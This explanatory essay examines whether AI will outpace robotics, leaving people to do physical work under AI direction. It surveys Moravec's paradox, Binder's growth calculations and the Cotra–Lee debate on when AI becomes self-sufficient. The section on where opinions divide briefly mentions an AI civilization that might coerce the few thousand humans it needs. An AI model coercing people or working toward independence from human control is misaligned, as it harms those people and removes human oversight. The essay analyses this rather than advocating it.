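# AI that outpaces robotics: scenarios in which people do the physical work under AI direction

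## What the scenario says and where the idea came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to match people at planning, design, programming and diagnosis years before anyone can build robots that replace human bodies at a reasonable price. People would then go on wiring buildings, repairing machines and nursing the sick, while AI systems chose the steps and checked the results. Work of this kind is AI-directed labour, and a phone or a headset is enough equipment for it. The hypothesis that a whole economy could run this way for a time joins three claims:

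1. AI comes to do most cognitive work, meaning work that needs no body on the spot.
2. Robots that are cheap, durable and easy to repair arrive later.
3. In the meantime people do the physical work, and AI systems direct them.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. AI progress could stall before AI can do most cognitive work, and human managers and engineers would then keep their jobs. Good robots could follow the AI within months, ending the arrangement soon after it began. Or people could keep the physical jobs without taking orders from software. An electrician might consult an AI system as she would a manual and still decide for herself, and a union or a legislature might reject AI direction altogether.

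The robot lag is the period in which AI can do most cognitive work but robots cannot yet do most physical work at a competitive cost. In the published conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about how long the lag will last. Lee describes a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. Such a machine might do a person's job in a demonstration, but it would not end the lag because it would be too expensive to compete with human workers.

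A repair job shows how people would work under AI direction. Suppose a data centre's cooling-water pump starts to leak, and the nearest free person has never opened a pump. She puts on a headset with a camera, a microphone and an earpiece. The AI system reads the maker's plate through the camera, finds the manual, and traces the leak to a worn seal where the spinning shaft enters the casing. It tells her to cut the power, padlock the switch, close the valves on both sides and drain the casing, then waits until the gauge reads zero before giving the next step. She takes out the bolts in the order the system gives, but one has seized. It looks normal on camera, but she can feel the metal starting to twist and says so, and the system tells her to apply penetrating oil and wait. Once the casing is open, she slides off the old seal and fits the new one, holding it by its edges because grease from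 a fingertip can spoil the polished faces. When the pump is running again, the system checks the sound of the bearings through her microphone.

An experienced mechanic would have known how to fix the pump and done the work herself. Here the AI system supplies the knowledge and the worker does the physical work. She depends on the system for her income, because she cannot do the job without the instructions from her headset. The system also depends on workers, because the chips it runs on will overheat if nobody fixes the pump. Any one worker is easy to replace, since the next person can wear the same headset, but the system cannot do without workers altogether.

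### Cognitive work, physical work and the cases in between

A rough test for cognitive work is whether a competent person could do it remotely with only a screen at the other end. Drafting a contract is cognitive work by this test, while wiring a house is physical work. Many jobs contain both. A teacher can explain algebra over video, but someone has to be in the room to keep twenty-five six-year-olds safe. A surgeon can operate from a console in another building, but surgery is still physical work because a machine has to hold the instruments at the patient's side. Driving is also physical work, but the car is already there, and cameras and software can supply the eyesight and control signals that the driver contributes.

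*The AI industrial explosion part 5*, an essay of July 2026, quantifies the mixture. It imagines a version of the US economy in which chips and robots replace all workers and which makes little besides machines, materials, energy and infrastructure, and it sorts the tasks in the occupations that economy would need. More than half of the work either disappears or could go to a remote worker, most of it routine paperwork, data collection and coordination. Operating machines such as cars and cranes makes up 6%, and reading instruments or inspecting parts another 8%. The remaining 33% takes movement and dexterity. Half of this manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors, and 18% is maintenance and repair. The pump belongs to this last group, which the essay rates as particularly hard to automate because breakdowns follow no routine and the broken part is often in a cramped space. The percentages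 leave out nursing, cooking and child care, which an economy devoted to making machines does not need, so they apply to heavy industry rather than the whole labour market.

Surgery and driving also raise a problem for the hypothesis. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all remote cognitive work at a competitive cost, it should be able to do teleoperation, which is the work people already do when they control machines from a distance. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, concludes that an AI system able to do every remote job can also operate a robot. AGI could be defined to cover programming and paperwork but not crane controls, though doing all remote work well already takes spatial reasoning and real-time control, and it is hard to see why an AI with those skills couldn't operate a crane. If Binder is right, AGI will include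 the ability to control robots, and robotics will lag only for as long as it takes to design and build enough suitable machines.

### Moravec's paradox

Long before the current generation of AI, roboticists expected robots to lag behind other uses of computers. In 1988 Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy are often harder for machines than tasks people find difficult.

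Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, illustrated the observation with a "landscape of human competence" that computer performance is slowly flooding, like rising water. Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. Moravec expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century.

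His explanation is evolutionary. Human ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years under pressure to find food and escape danger, so people inherit such good perception and movement that both feel effortless and seem simple. Arithmetic is recent, and people are bad at it. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, estimated that people use tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second, and that the same brain, rewired into arithmetic circuits, would outperform early computers by a factor of a million. Those computers looked brilliant because they did something people do poorly. To estimate how far computers lagged at what people do well, Moravec started with the retina. Its circuits detect edges and motion about ten million times a second, and a robot vision program needs at least a hundred instructions for each detection, or at least 1 billion instructions per second.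 He then scaled this up by mass to the whole brain, an extrapolation he called risky, and got almost 100 trillion instructions per second, about a million times what the personal computers of 1999 could do.

The same article opens with a brief version of the present hypothesis. Moravec wrote that computers might soon automate most needs for information, while construction, repair, cleaning and transport "will remain in human hands". He attributed this to the limits of computers rather than of robot bodies. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he maintained that arms and other mechanisms adequate for manual work already existed, and that the missing part was the computer-based brain. He had hoped for robots able to do almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010, but they had not arrived by then. His reasoning therefore predicts a robot lag that better computers and software should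 close. Anyone who expects the lag to last long after AGI needs a further reason, which has to come from the robots' hands, price or upkeep.

Moravec's paradox is not enough to support a forecast that AI will automate cognitive work before physical work. According to Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, how hard a task is for people correlates at best weakly with how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s and only matched people at picking out the cats in a photograph in the 2010s. However, a weak correlation doesn't mean that the tasks people find harder are easier for AI, and it can't be used to predict when AI will master them. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has ever checked the claim, although a strong reading of it would imply that AI will automate scientific research before folding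 clothes. Robots can now fold laundry, as Binder notes, while people still take part in scientific research. Moravec's own landscape has a similar problem, since he put social interaction on the peaks, but machines could converse fluently well before they had skilled hands. None of this shows that physical work is easy to automate, and a robot that can fold a shirt may still cost far more than a person who does it.

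### Reasons to expect cognition first

The more recent arguments concern how developers train AI and how factories make robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, collects several of them.

One reason AI may outpace robotics is that physical work produces less training data. Office work produces documents, meeting notes and code that developers can train a model on, but hardly anyone records how hard a plumber turns a wrench. To get comparable data for robots, researchers usually have people teleoperate a machine through a task many times, then train a model to imitate them, so each example takes both human and machine time to produce.

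Practice is also slower and more expensive in the physical world. A program learning to write code can fail a million times overnight without breaking anything, but when a robot arm drops a part, someone has to pick it up, and the arm wears out with use. Simulators help to the extent that their physics matches reality, but they don't yet model many kinds of handling well. More money may reduce this obstacle. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* points out that a grasp or a fine adjustment takes only a second or two, so a large fleet of arms could make an enormous number of attempts.

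Customers also demand reliability. Moravec described buyers of early mobile robots who rejected machines that worked flawlessly for a month and then rolled over an employee's foot or fell down the stairs. They wanted six months between failures. A chatbot's bad answer is often easy to discard, but a heavy robot that falls down the stairs can injure someone.

The strongest reason to expect AI to outpace robotics is that software can be copied faster than robots can be built. Once developers have trained a powerful model, they can run millions of copies in parallel. Davidson and Hadshar expect that it would take years to produce millions of even a perfect humanoid robot. Robot skills are also software, and Moravec pointed out in 1998 that machines, unlike animals, can copy what they learn directly to one another. When one robot learns to change a pump seal, every robot of that model can do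 it the same day, but this doesn't increase the number of robots.

Davidson and Hadshar also compare rates of improvement, but their evidence here is thinner. The computation a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. For robot technology, they guess at a doubling every one to four years. The fast end of that range is based on a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, and the slow end on the bank's earlier forecast of 15–20%. At the fast end, robots would be improving faster than chips. Davidson and Hadshar may still be right about the comparison, but the argument about copying does not depend on it.

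### From Moravec to self-sufficient AI

Moravec foresaw that physical jobs would stay with people, but he did not say who would direct them. In Marshall Brain's story *Manna* (2003), software directs fast-food workers step by step through headsets, at a time when robots cannot yet take over their tasks.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, applied the idea to economics in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He described a world with so much machine intelligence that workers' physical labor is worth more than their mental labor, and in which an untrained person with a smartphone on a headset could do skilled construction work. Shulman saw this as a brief opening phase. People under AI direction would build robots, and once there were nearly as many robots as people, human physical labor would lose its economic value too.

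Davidson and Hadshar gave the phase a name and a place in a sequence. Their subject is the industrial explosion, very fast growth in physical production once robots and factories can build more robots and factories, and they divide it into three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour**, in which AI systems raise the output of human workers through advice and coordination.
- **Fully autonomous robot factories**, in which robots and other machines under AI control replace human physical labour.
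- **Nanotechnology**, in which machines on a very small scale do the building.

Human labour comes first in this order because it requires advances only in cognition; the phones, cameras and microphones already exist. Robots come next because people can work only so efficiently, however good their instructions are. Nanotechnology comes last, on the reasoning that small things are quicker to build than large ones, as bacteria multiply faster than large organisms. Davidson and Hadshar offer this as a rough scheme. They expect robots to replace people gradually, with people still doing the tasks where they keep a strong advantage, and they allow that societies might choose to stop along the way.

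Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, asked when AI would stop needing people. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough machines and infrastructure to maintain and multiply themselves if every human died. In a later post, she put the automation of AI research before the automation of AI production (the chips, factories and power plants behind AI). She expects that once AI research is automated, automating production would mainly require deploying AI in enough places and manufacturing enough actuators, the motors and similar devices that turn a control signal into movement.

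In her conversation with Lee, she asked about a halfway point in which an AI population depends on the unskilled labour of people wearing earpieces and head-mounted cameras. Lee thought this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he doubted that people would put up with it.

### Where opinions divide

The main dispute is over how long robots will lag behind AI, which depends partly on what today's robots lack. Binder holds that hardware is not the bottleneck, and Cotra leans the same way, while Lee points to the human hand, energy use and the cost of repairs. If robots lack only good control, AGI supplies it, but if they need better bodies, someone still has to invent them. The lag would then also depend on how fast factories can build the new robots and how long each one works before its motors wear out.

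Opinions also differ on how much more people could produce in the meantime with an AI system choosing their steps, and whether they would earn more for it. Davidson and Hadshar think pay for physical work might rise, but are less sure of it if many former office workers compete for the same jobs. Workers might also reject this way of working, or accept it only on terms that slow it down.

The last dispute is whether AI's need for human labor gives people any protection, which depends partly on how many workers it needs. Cotra has raised the possibility that an AI civilization with millions of robots could need only a few thousand people, few enough that it might coerce them or find volunteers. Lee thinks the mines, forests and telephone poles of a modern economy would require far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

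## The case that robots will follow AI within a few years

Damon Binder, who trained as a physicist and works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed case that robots will follow AI within a few years. He gives the argument in an August 2026 essay and the calculations in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which he posts on the forum LessWrong as djbinder. He reasons that AGI could operate machines, that engineers could design machines good enough for nearly all industrial work, and that factories could produce them within several years. AI systems would depend on people for physical work during those years and much less afterwards.

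### Control, hands and redesign

A person learning to operate an unfamiliar machine is passable within hours and proficient within months. Binder expects an AI system that can already do every remote job to learn at least as quickly. Reaction time is a difficulty, because a slipping part must be corrected within a fraction of a second and the large models that plan a job are too slow to do that. Robotics companies address this by pairing a slow model for high-level reasoning with a fast controller that moves the arm.

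Binder points to teleoperation as evidence that machines can do skilled work under good control. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built underwater structures and performed surgery the same way. Teleoperation made sense only where a person could not be present, because the owner had to pay for a machine as well as an operator. If software can do the operator's part, the machine becomes worth building for ordinary jobs too. Binder thinks this also explains why good general-purpose robot bodies are rare, since until recently nobody had software that could use one.

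Teleoperation is good evidence that machines can do a task, but weaker evidence that they can do it cheaply. A manipulator that takes ten minutes to do a one-minute job is acceptable in a nuclear laboratory but too slow for a building contractor. Researchers who record people operating robots today also mostly choose light household and tabletop work, with few examples of tool use or tasks that require much force.

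Binder grants that no robot hand matches a human one, but he doubts that most work needs such a hand. Amputees farm, weld and work in construction with a split hook, which has two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. People with anaesthetised fingertips grip too hard and fumble quick movements, but can still pick up a full glass without spilling it. So intelligence and patience can make up for a poor gripper. The comparison is weaker for whole robots, because the amputee still has a human shoulder and back, and often a second hand. Lee and the roboticist Rodney Brooks consider the human hand's abilities far more important than Binder does.

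Factories could also change the work to suit the machines. Much of it takes dexterity only because engineers designed it for people. A robot doesn't have to grip a screwdriver if a technician can bolt one to its arm, and automatic screwdriving stations already detect a crossed thread from the twisting force. Replacing a cooling pump with a leaking seal would be simple if the manufacturer had built the pump as a cartridge. A robot could pull out the whole unit, slide a spare onto guide pins and send the old one to a workbench, much as airlines and data centres already swap modules. But redesign doesn't help with the pumps and cramped machine rooms that already exist. Binder expects owners to scrap some of these and keep paying people to maintain others.

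### The tasks that need hands

In the fifth part of his series, Binder estimates that more than half of the work in a machine-building economy requires no physical presence and that a third requires movement and dexterity. He based these figures on O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of jobs, which divides each occupation into detailed activities. He weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it, then sorted them by what it would take to automate them. Automating cars and cranes would take little more than added sensors, and fixed instruments or a cheap drone could do most of the measuring and inspecting.

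The weights are based on numbers of people rather than hours, so an activity that takes ten minutes a day can weigh as much as one that fills a shift. Automating half of the tasks also doesn't remove half of the workers from a site. An electrician whose AI system does her paperwork has more time for wiring, but someone still has to drive to each building and do the work.

Among manual tasks, Binder is most confident about those in factories, because a factory's owner can control the layout and the flow of parts. He did not grade construction tasks one at a time. He relies on a general judgement that the work is coarse and the pieces large, so ordinary engineering should be enough to produce suitable machines. He expects roughly human-shaped robots to manage most jobs in installation, maintenance and repair, which make up about 6% of all labour in this economy.

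Binder concedes that some tasks would be hard to automate. Cables are difficult because they have no fixed shape. Machines can cut, strip and crimp wire, but none can lay out a complete wiring harness, the bundle of cables that runs through a car or an aircraft. Work done by feel, out of sight, may take the longest to automate. A mechanic can reach behind a flange and seat a connector she cannot see, but today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. Binder guesses that engineers who had to automate everything today would fail at a few percent of the tasks and could automate a larger share only awkwardly.

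### How fast a machine economy could double

If machines could do all of this work, the number of workers would no longer limit production. Binder estimates how fast output could then grow using input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Government tables list what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore go into aluminium, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder uses both sets of tables to calculate the fastest possible growth if every industry put its whole output into making more machines, materials and factories.

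In matrix form the equation is x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists what each industry produces in a year and g is the growth rate. A gives the inputs that each dollar of output uses up, D the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and B the stock of equipment and buildings that a dollar of yearly output requires. With only one industry, g = (1 − A − D) / B. Suppose a dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of equipment, and that producing a dollar a year requires 80 cents' worth of equipment and buildings. The remaining 40 cents buys half that amount of new equipment and buildings, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in about 1.4 years.

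In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves the equation for 398 US industries using 2017 data. The table below converts his growth rates into doubling times in years. Each row includes the costs from the rows above it. The right-hand column assumes that plants run day and night except for maintenance, as in a wartime mobilisation.

| Cost added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
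|---|---|---|
| None (machine labour is free) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots at $30,000 each, plus computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delivery and construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Binder's headline figure, a doubling roughly every year, leaves out consumption. If people consume about half of the output, a doubling takes two or three years. He expects competition between companies and countries to keep consumption below that share. Physical output now takes decades to double, far longer than even the slowest figure in the table. An extra factory is of little use today without workers to staff it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces what has worn out.

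Robots would make up only 1.4% of this economy's output, against 17% for machinery and almost 20% for construction, so their price matters less than one might expect. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time with plants run as they are now would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1. The same calculation roughly covers robots that wear out ten times sooner than planned, but not robots that break within days, like the prototype Lee describes.

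Binder probably underestimates the growth rate because he holds production methods at those of 2017. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he instead lets industries choose methods suited to cheap machine labour, including some from 1947, when American factories used more workers and less equipment. This cuts the doubling time to between four and eight months. It cannot shorten the delay between AI and robots, though, because it relies on machine labour at about 8% of today's wages, which only robots that already work well could supply.

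The assumption that machines can do everything is much less cautious. Binder writes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. His own result also depends on a claim about technology. Vasco Grilo raised this when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commenting that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is a fair criticism of the growth calculation, which assumes automation. Any estimate of likelihood has to come from the arguments about control, hands and redesign.

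Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised two further doubts. One thought that advanced chips might limit growth, if not at the first doubling then perhaps after the fourth, because the industry that makes them is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital involved and that the industry could offset long lead times by expanding more, but he said he had not studied this in detail and that his tables might hide the problem inside a larger sector. Another reader asked who would buy so many goods. Binder's essay partly addresses this. Bringing everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is enough demand for at least three doublings, if the machines' owners are willing to share what they make.

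### The years of build-out

Growth could not start at this speed, because today's economy makes many consumer goods but few of the machine tools that make other machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how long the transition would take. He begins with a simple case in which investors put a share s of national income into robot-run factories every year, and the factories reinvest everything they make and grow at rate g. If it takes v dollars of plant to produce a dollar of output a year, the new factories match the old economy, doubling total output, after (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s) years. Because s is inside the logarithm, changing it has little effect on the result. Output doubles in about five years if investors put in 13% of national income, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1%.

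His fuller model covers 71 industries and keeps consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months, but energy takes 4.3 years, or 2.4 if plants run day and night, because power generation needs a lot of capital and is already a large part of the economy. Construction delays and saving habits lengthen these times. With plants running day and night, a half-year construction delay and half of income invested, the first doubling again takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year delay and a savings rate of 30%, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

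In the model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. If they worked nearly around the clock, they would supply about as many hours as 80 million people, roughly half the American workforce. The robot lag in the United States could therefore end about four years after factories had designs worth building, if each robot did as much in an hour as a person. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* provides a partial historical check. It estimates that production of the more established kinds of robot might double every 10 to 16 months if demand rose as sharply as demand for weapons did in the Second World War.

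Design work could add to the four years, though Binder thinks most of it would overlap with the build-out, since AI systems could operate the first imperfect robots, report what went wrong and improve the next version. He also notes that investors may take a while to commit money and that early construction may go slowly. The later AGI arrives, the shorter the lag is likely to be, because robot makers will have had longer to expand. If AGI comes in 2036, he can imagine millions of robots already at work.

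People would do most of the physical work in the meantime, and demand for their labor might well rise. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, underused factories to increase production, and the prices of physical goods to rise before they fall. Former office workers could join in, relying on AI systems to tell them what to do, and the AI systems would depend on human workers for their own expansion.

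Governments could slow the build-out with regulation. Binder doubts they could stop it, because a state that bans the robots would lose the profits to its neighbour, and a country that bans them would fall behind its rivals in industrial and military strength. If he is right, the robot lag would end first in the most permissive places and could last much longer in others.

### If one task in twenty stays human

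Binder argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not stop production from growing. If people must still do one task in 20, he says, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since everyone who used to do the other 19 could move to that one.

The arithmetic is sound. Suppose 100 workers divide their time equally among 20 tasks. Once machines do 19 of them, all 100 workers can spend their whole day on the last, which supports 20 times the output. In general, if machines take over all but a fraction h of the labour, output can grow by a factor of 1/h. A 20-fold expansion would take a little over four years at Binder's headline rate of one doubling a year. If machines failed at all the tasks that take movement and dexterity, a third of the total, output could only triple, which would take about a year and a half at the same rate.

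Workers would also have to be free to change jobs and relocate. Retraining may be the easier part, since AI direction could let a former accountant plug in cables with little practice. But the remaining tasks would be scattered over mines, power lines and building sites, and an accountant in Chicago may not want to move to a copper mine. Industries that kept more human tasks would run short of people first unless they could draw workers from elsewhere, and hospitals and schools would be competing for the same people. But the pool of workers is larger than the 20-fold figure implies, because it would also include people from offices and shops unrelated to making machines.

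Even if all of this goes smoothly, the reply is a better argument for fast growth than for a short robot lag. During the 20-fold expansion, a great many people would be doing physical work all day, and production could not go on without them. Binder expects engineers to have automated the final tasks by the end of the expansion. They would have good reason to try, because a shortage of workers for a bottleneck task, one that output depends on, would make a robot that could do it extremely valuable. But the remaining tasks would be the ones that every earlier attempt had failed to automate, so progress on the first 19 is a poor guide to how long the last will take.

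### Cotra's forecast

Cotra reaches a similar conclusion about timing without a model of the economy. In January 2026 she wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably go on maintaining and multiplying themselves for centuries. Self-sufficiency is a stricter test than the end of the robot lag in one respect, because machines would have to do every task in the AI supply chain, including the few percent that Binder expects to be hard to automate. It is looser in other respects, because the machines would not have to be cheaper than people or provide services such as nursing.

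She expects this so soon mainly because she thinks poor software holds robots back more than poor hardware does. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, she compares humanoid robots to self-driving cars, which in her view also had to wait for better software. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, but the robots are not yet very useful. If software is the reason, better AI would make both existing and new robots useful, and the remaining question would be how many more to build. She expects physical skills to arrive together, as coding, conversation and essay writing did when developers trained language models on very broad data.

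Running a chip factory depends heavily on know-how that nobody has written down. Cotra expects companies to train AI on tasks that require this know-how because automating them would be profitable, and she expects later systems to work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. She thinks that once AI is capable of the work, regulation, habit and physical obstacles would delay its use within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years. The industry is lightly regulated and quick to adopt new tools, and AI companies could take over suppliers that lag behind. Such a short delay seems more plausible for chip design than for mines and electric utilities, where permits are slow and equipment lasts for decades.

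In setting her dates, Cotra also gives some weight to a route in which very capable AI systems direct laboratory research and invent tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, that would make humanoids unnecessary. Her estimate runs from the present rather than from the arrival of AGI, so it doesn't directly give the length of the robot lag. Weeks after making her predictions for 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. Faster progress in software brings AGI closer, but it also lengthens the robot lag unless robot bodies improve as quickly.

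Cotra would like to know whether $100 million could buy one excellent robot hand. If it could, the obstacle would be cost, which usually falls as manufacturers gain experience. If nobody can make such a hand at any price, her view that bodies are the smaller problem would be harder to defend. She would also push back her dates for the robot route if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years.

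## The case that human bodies will be needed for decades

In a conversation with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee gave a median estimate of 50 years until AI is self-sufficient and no longer needs human workers. He put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance of it never happening at 10–20%. He is less sceptical about intelligence, and would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. On those dates, AI would still depend on people for physical work for about forty years after it gained those abilities.

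Self-sufficient AI needs machines for every task in its supply chain, so it could come well after the robot lag ends. Some of Lee's arguments are reasons to expect a long lag, but others are only reasons to expect that a little human work will remain after it.

### From a prototype to a fleet

Lee thinks nobody has yet built a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person. Once somebody does, he expects another 10 to 20 years to pass before there are 100 million or a billion robots that are affordable and easy to repair. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of places. A robot isn't worth buying, however well it moves, if a motor in its elbow grinds down after a week and it has to go back to the factory.

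Cotra asked Lee whether he would change his mind if everyone agreed that a robot body was good enough and production doubled every year, so that one could extend the trend as with solar panels. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production is under way. Extending the trend also gives a result within his range, since a stock of 10,000 robots that doubles every year takes about 13 years to reach 100 million. But he doubts that anyone can predict when breakdowns will become rare enough for the trend to start. Ten years ago, he says, the software of the driverless-taxi company Waymo handled 99% of cases correctly, and it proved very hard to forecast when it would reach 99.99%.

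AGI would help more with designing robots than with testing them. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out that researchers can test an automated AI researcher entirely inside a computer, but have to test a better robot algorithm in expensive real-world trials. An elbow motor that has to last for years needs such trials too.

Lee's case depends more on upkeep than on dexterity. He grants that a large number of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after engineers fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would persuade him he was wrong.

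He gives a separate reason why full replacement might never come. Engineers can build an airliner, but not a bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a real one. They may be just as far from building a hand out of steel and plastic that heals after a cut. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy the human body soon, but a robot could do a person's work without copying the body, just as airliners carry passengers without landing on branches. For example, a robot doesn't need to heal if another robot can replace its finger.

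### The last few percent of a job

Humanoids also have to compete with simpler machines. Lee says that for most factory tasks, a cheaper and tougher robot can already do 90% of the work if a person puts the box of parts beside it. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job this way, hire someone to do the rest, and then expand the whole operation. People and robots would be complements, since each additional robot would make the person who loads and repairs it more valuable. Binder's calculation for an economy in which one task in 20 stays human also has people doing physical work throughout the expansion.

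The remaining tasks would be spread across the world. Lee's examples are mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable, and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. If an AI system needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. Suppose the machines need human help for only one hour a day, but at unpredictable times, and production stops until help comes. Keeping someone on site for all 168 hours of the week would take more than four people working 40-hour weeks, even though they would do only seven hours of work between them. The number of workers therefore falls much more slowly than the amount of work.

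A mine could run with fewer people if it kept spare machines and let faults wait for a travelling crew. An economy devoted to sustaining AI would probably also need fewer mines than today's economy does. Still, Lee is right that a few thousand people gathered in one place couldn't do all these jobs. He is unsure whether the total would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the supply chain and count them.

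But the argument is better evidence of how many people AI would need than of how long it would need them. Because robots can copy skills from one another, the scattering of the poles mainly affects how many robots the owners have to buy. The owners can also station robots beside a copper mine, where many office workers would not want to live.

### Driverless cars as a precedent

Lee's scepticism comes largely from reporting on machines that worked well but spread slowly. About six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They seemed useful and needed no technological breakthrough, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects a mixture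 of repairs, the human labour the robots still require and thin profits. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks counted at least three people in every such delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who stands by in case of trouble.

Driverless cars have been slow to spread. Rodney Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. He rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and by August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) concludes from this and other cases that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, that hardware takes longer, and that a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the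 world economy.

Driverless cars have been delayed both by a lack of capable software and by the time it takes to build factories, get permits and organise repairs. Cotra points out that software was the obstacle for most of the time since 1987. If AGI comes before good robots, it could remove the software delay but leave the other.

The people who still help Waymo's cars illustrate the difference. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests came in at once that stationary cars blocked junctions. AGI could answer these requests and passengers' calls to customer service, but it could not close a door that a passenger has left open. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes how Waymo pays people around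 $20 for small jobs like this through an app called Honk. The AI system needs a worker's hands here in the way Lee expects, although a motor in the door could also do the job.

The delay in deployment could still be long. AI as Normal Technology notes that electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and that breakthroughs may spread especially slowly because the infrastructure around them doesn't exist yet. When a reader suggested that such cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks answered that people always think their own time is different. But none of the technologies in his examples could do the engineering needed for their own spread, so the examples are a weak guide to what happens after AGI.

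A more useful figure comes from SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which scaled up faster than Brooks had foreseen. Its total number of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, a rate he calls very high for any complex technology. At that rate, a stock of 10,000 robots would take almost 29 years to reach 100 million, compared with 13 years if it doubled annually. The precedents are a good argument against a changeover within two or three years of AGI, but on their own they don't show that it would take fifty.

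### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee also asks whether AI systems would know enough to run the machines. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the equipment and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it on the job and find it hard to put into words.

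Cotra expected companies to train AI on such work because it would be profitable. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, thought the incentive was much stronger than for pavement robots, since the United States wants more chip factories and lacks trained people to staff them. Lee doubted that automation would help much. He assumed that most routine tasks in these factories were already automated, and that companies employed the remaining people mainly to fix machines, sometimes in the middle of the night. Cotra replied that AI companies were already asking for more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could supply, so anything that helped TSMC expand would be valuable.

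Cotra's argument is more convincing here. In Lee's thought experiment every expert disappears overnight, but in practice AI systems would work beside the experts for years and could ask them questions. AI-directed labour would speed up this learning, because a technician wearing a camera and a microphone would record every repair she makes. Remote jobs also depend on unwritten know-how, so AI that could do all of them would already be good at picking it up. Collier's own doubt is harder to answer. The chip industry depends on many small suppliers, and nobody would earn much by training AI on the quirks of each one. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would handle such work, but this assumes that those robots exist.

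### Brooks's argument from touch

Brooks thinks that today's humanoid robots are not on course to acquire people's manual know-how. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticised companies such as Figure and Tesla, which want to build human-shaped robots that can do existing jobs without any change to the workplace. Both companies planned to train their robots largely on video of people using their hands. At Tesla, workers fold T-shirts and pick things up while wearing helmets and backpacks that carry five cameras.

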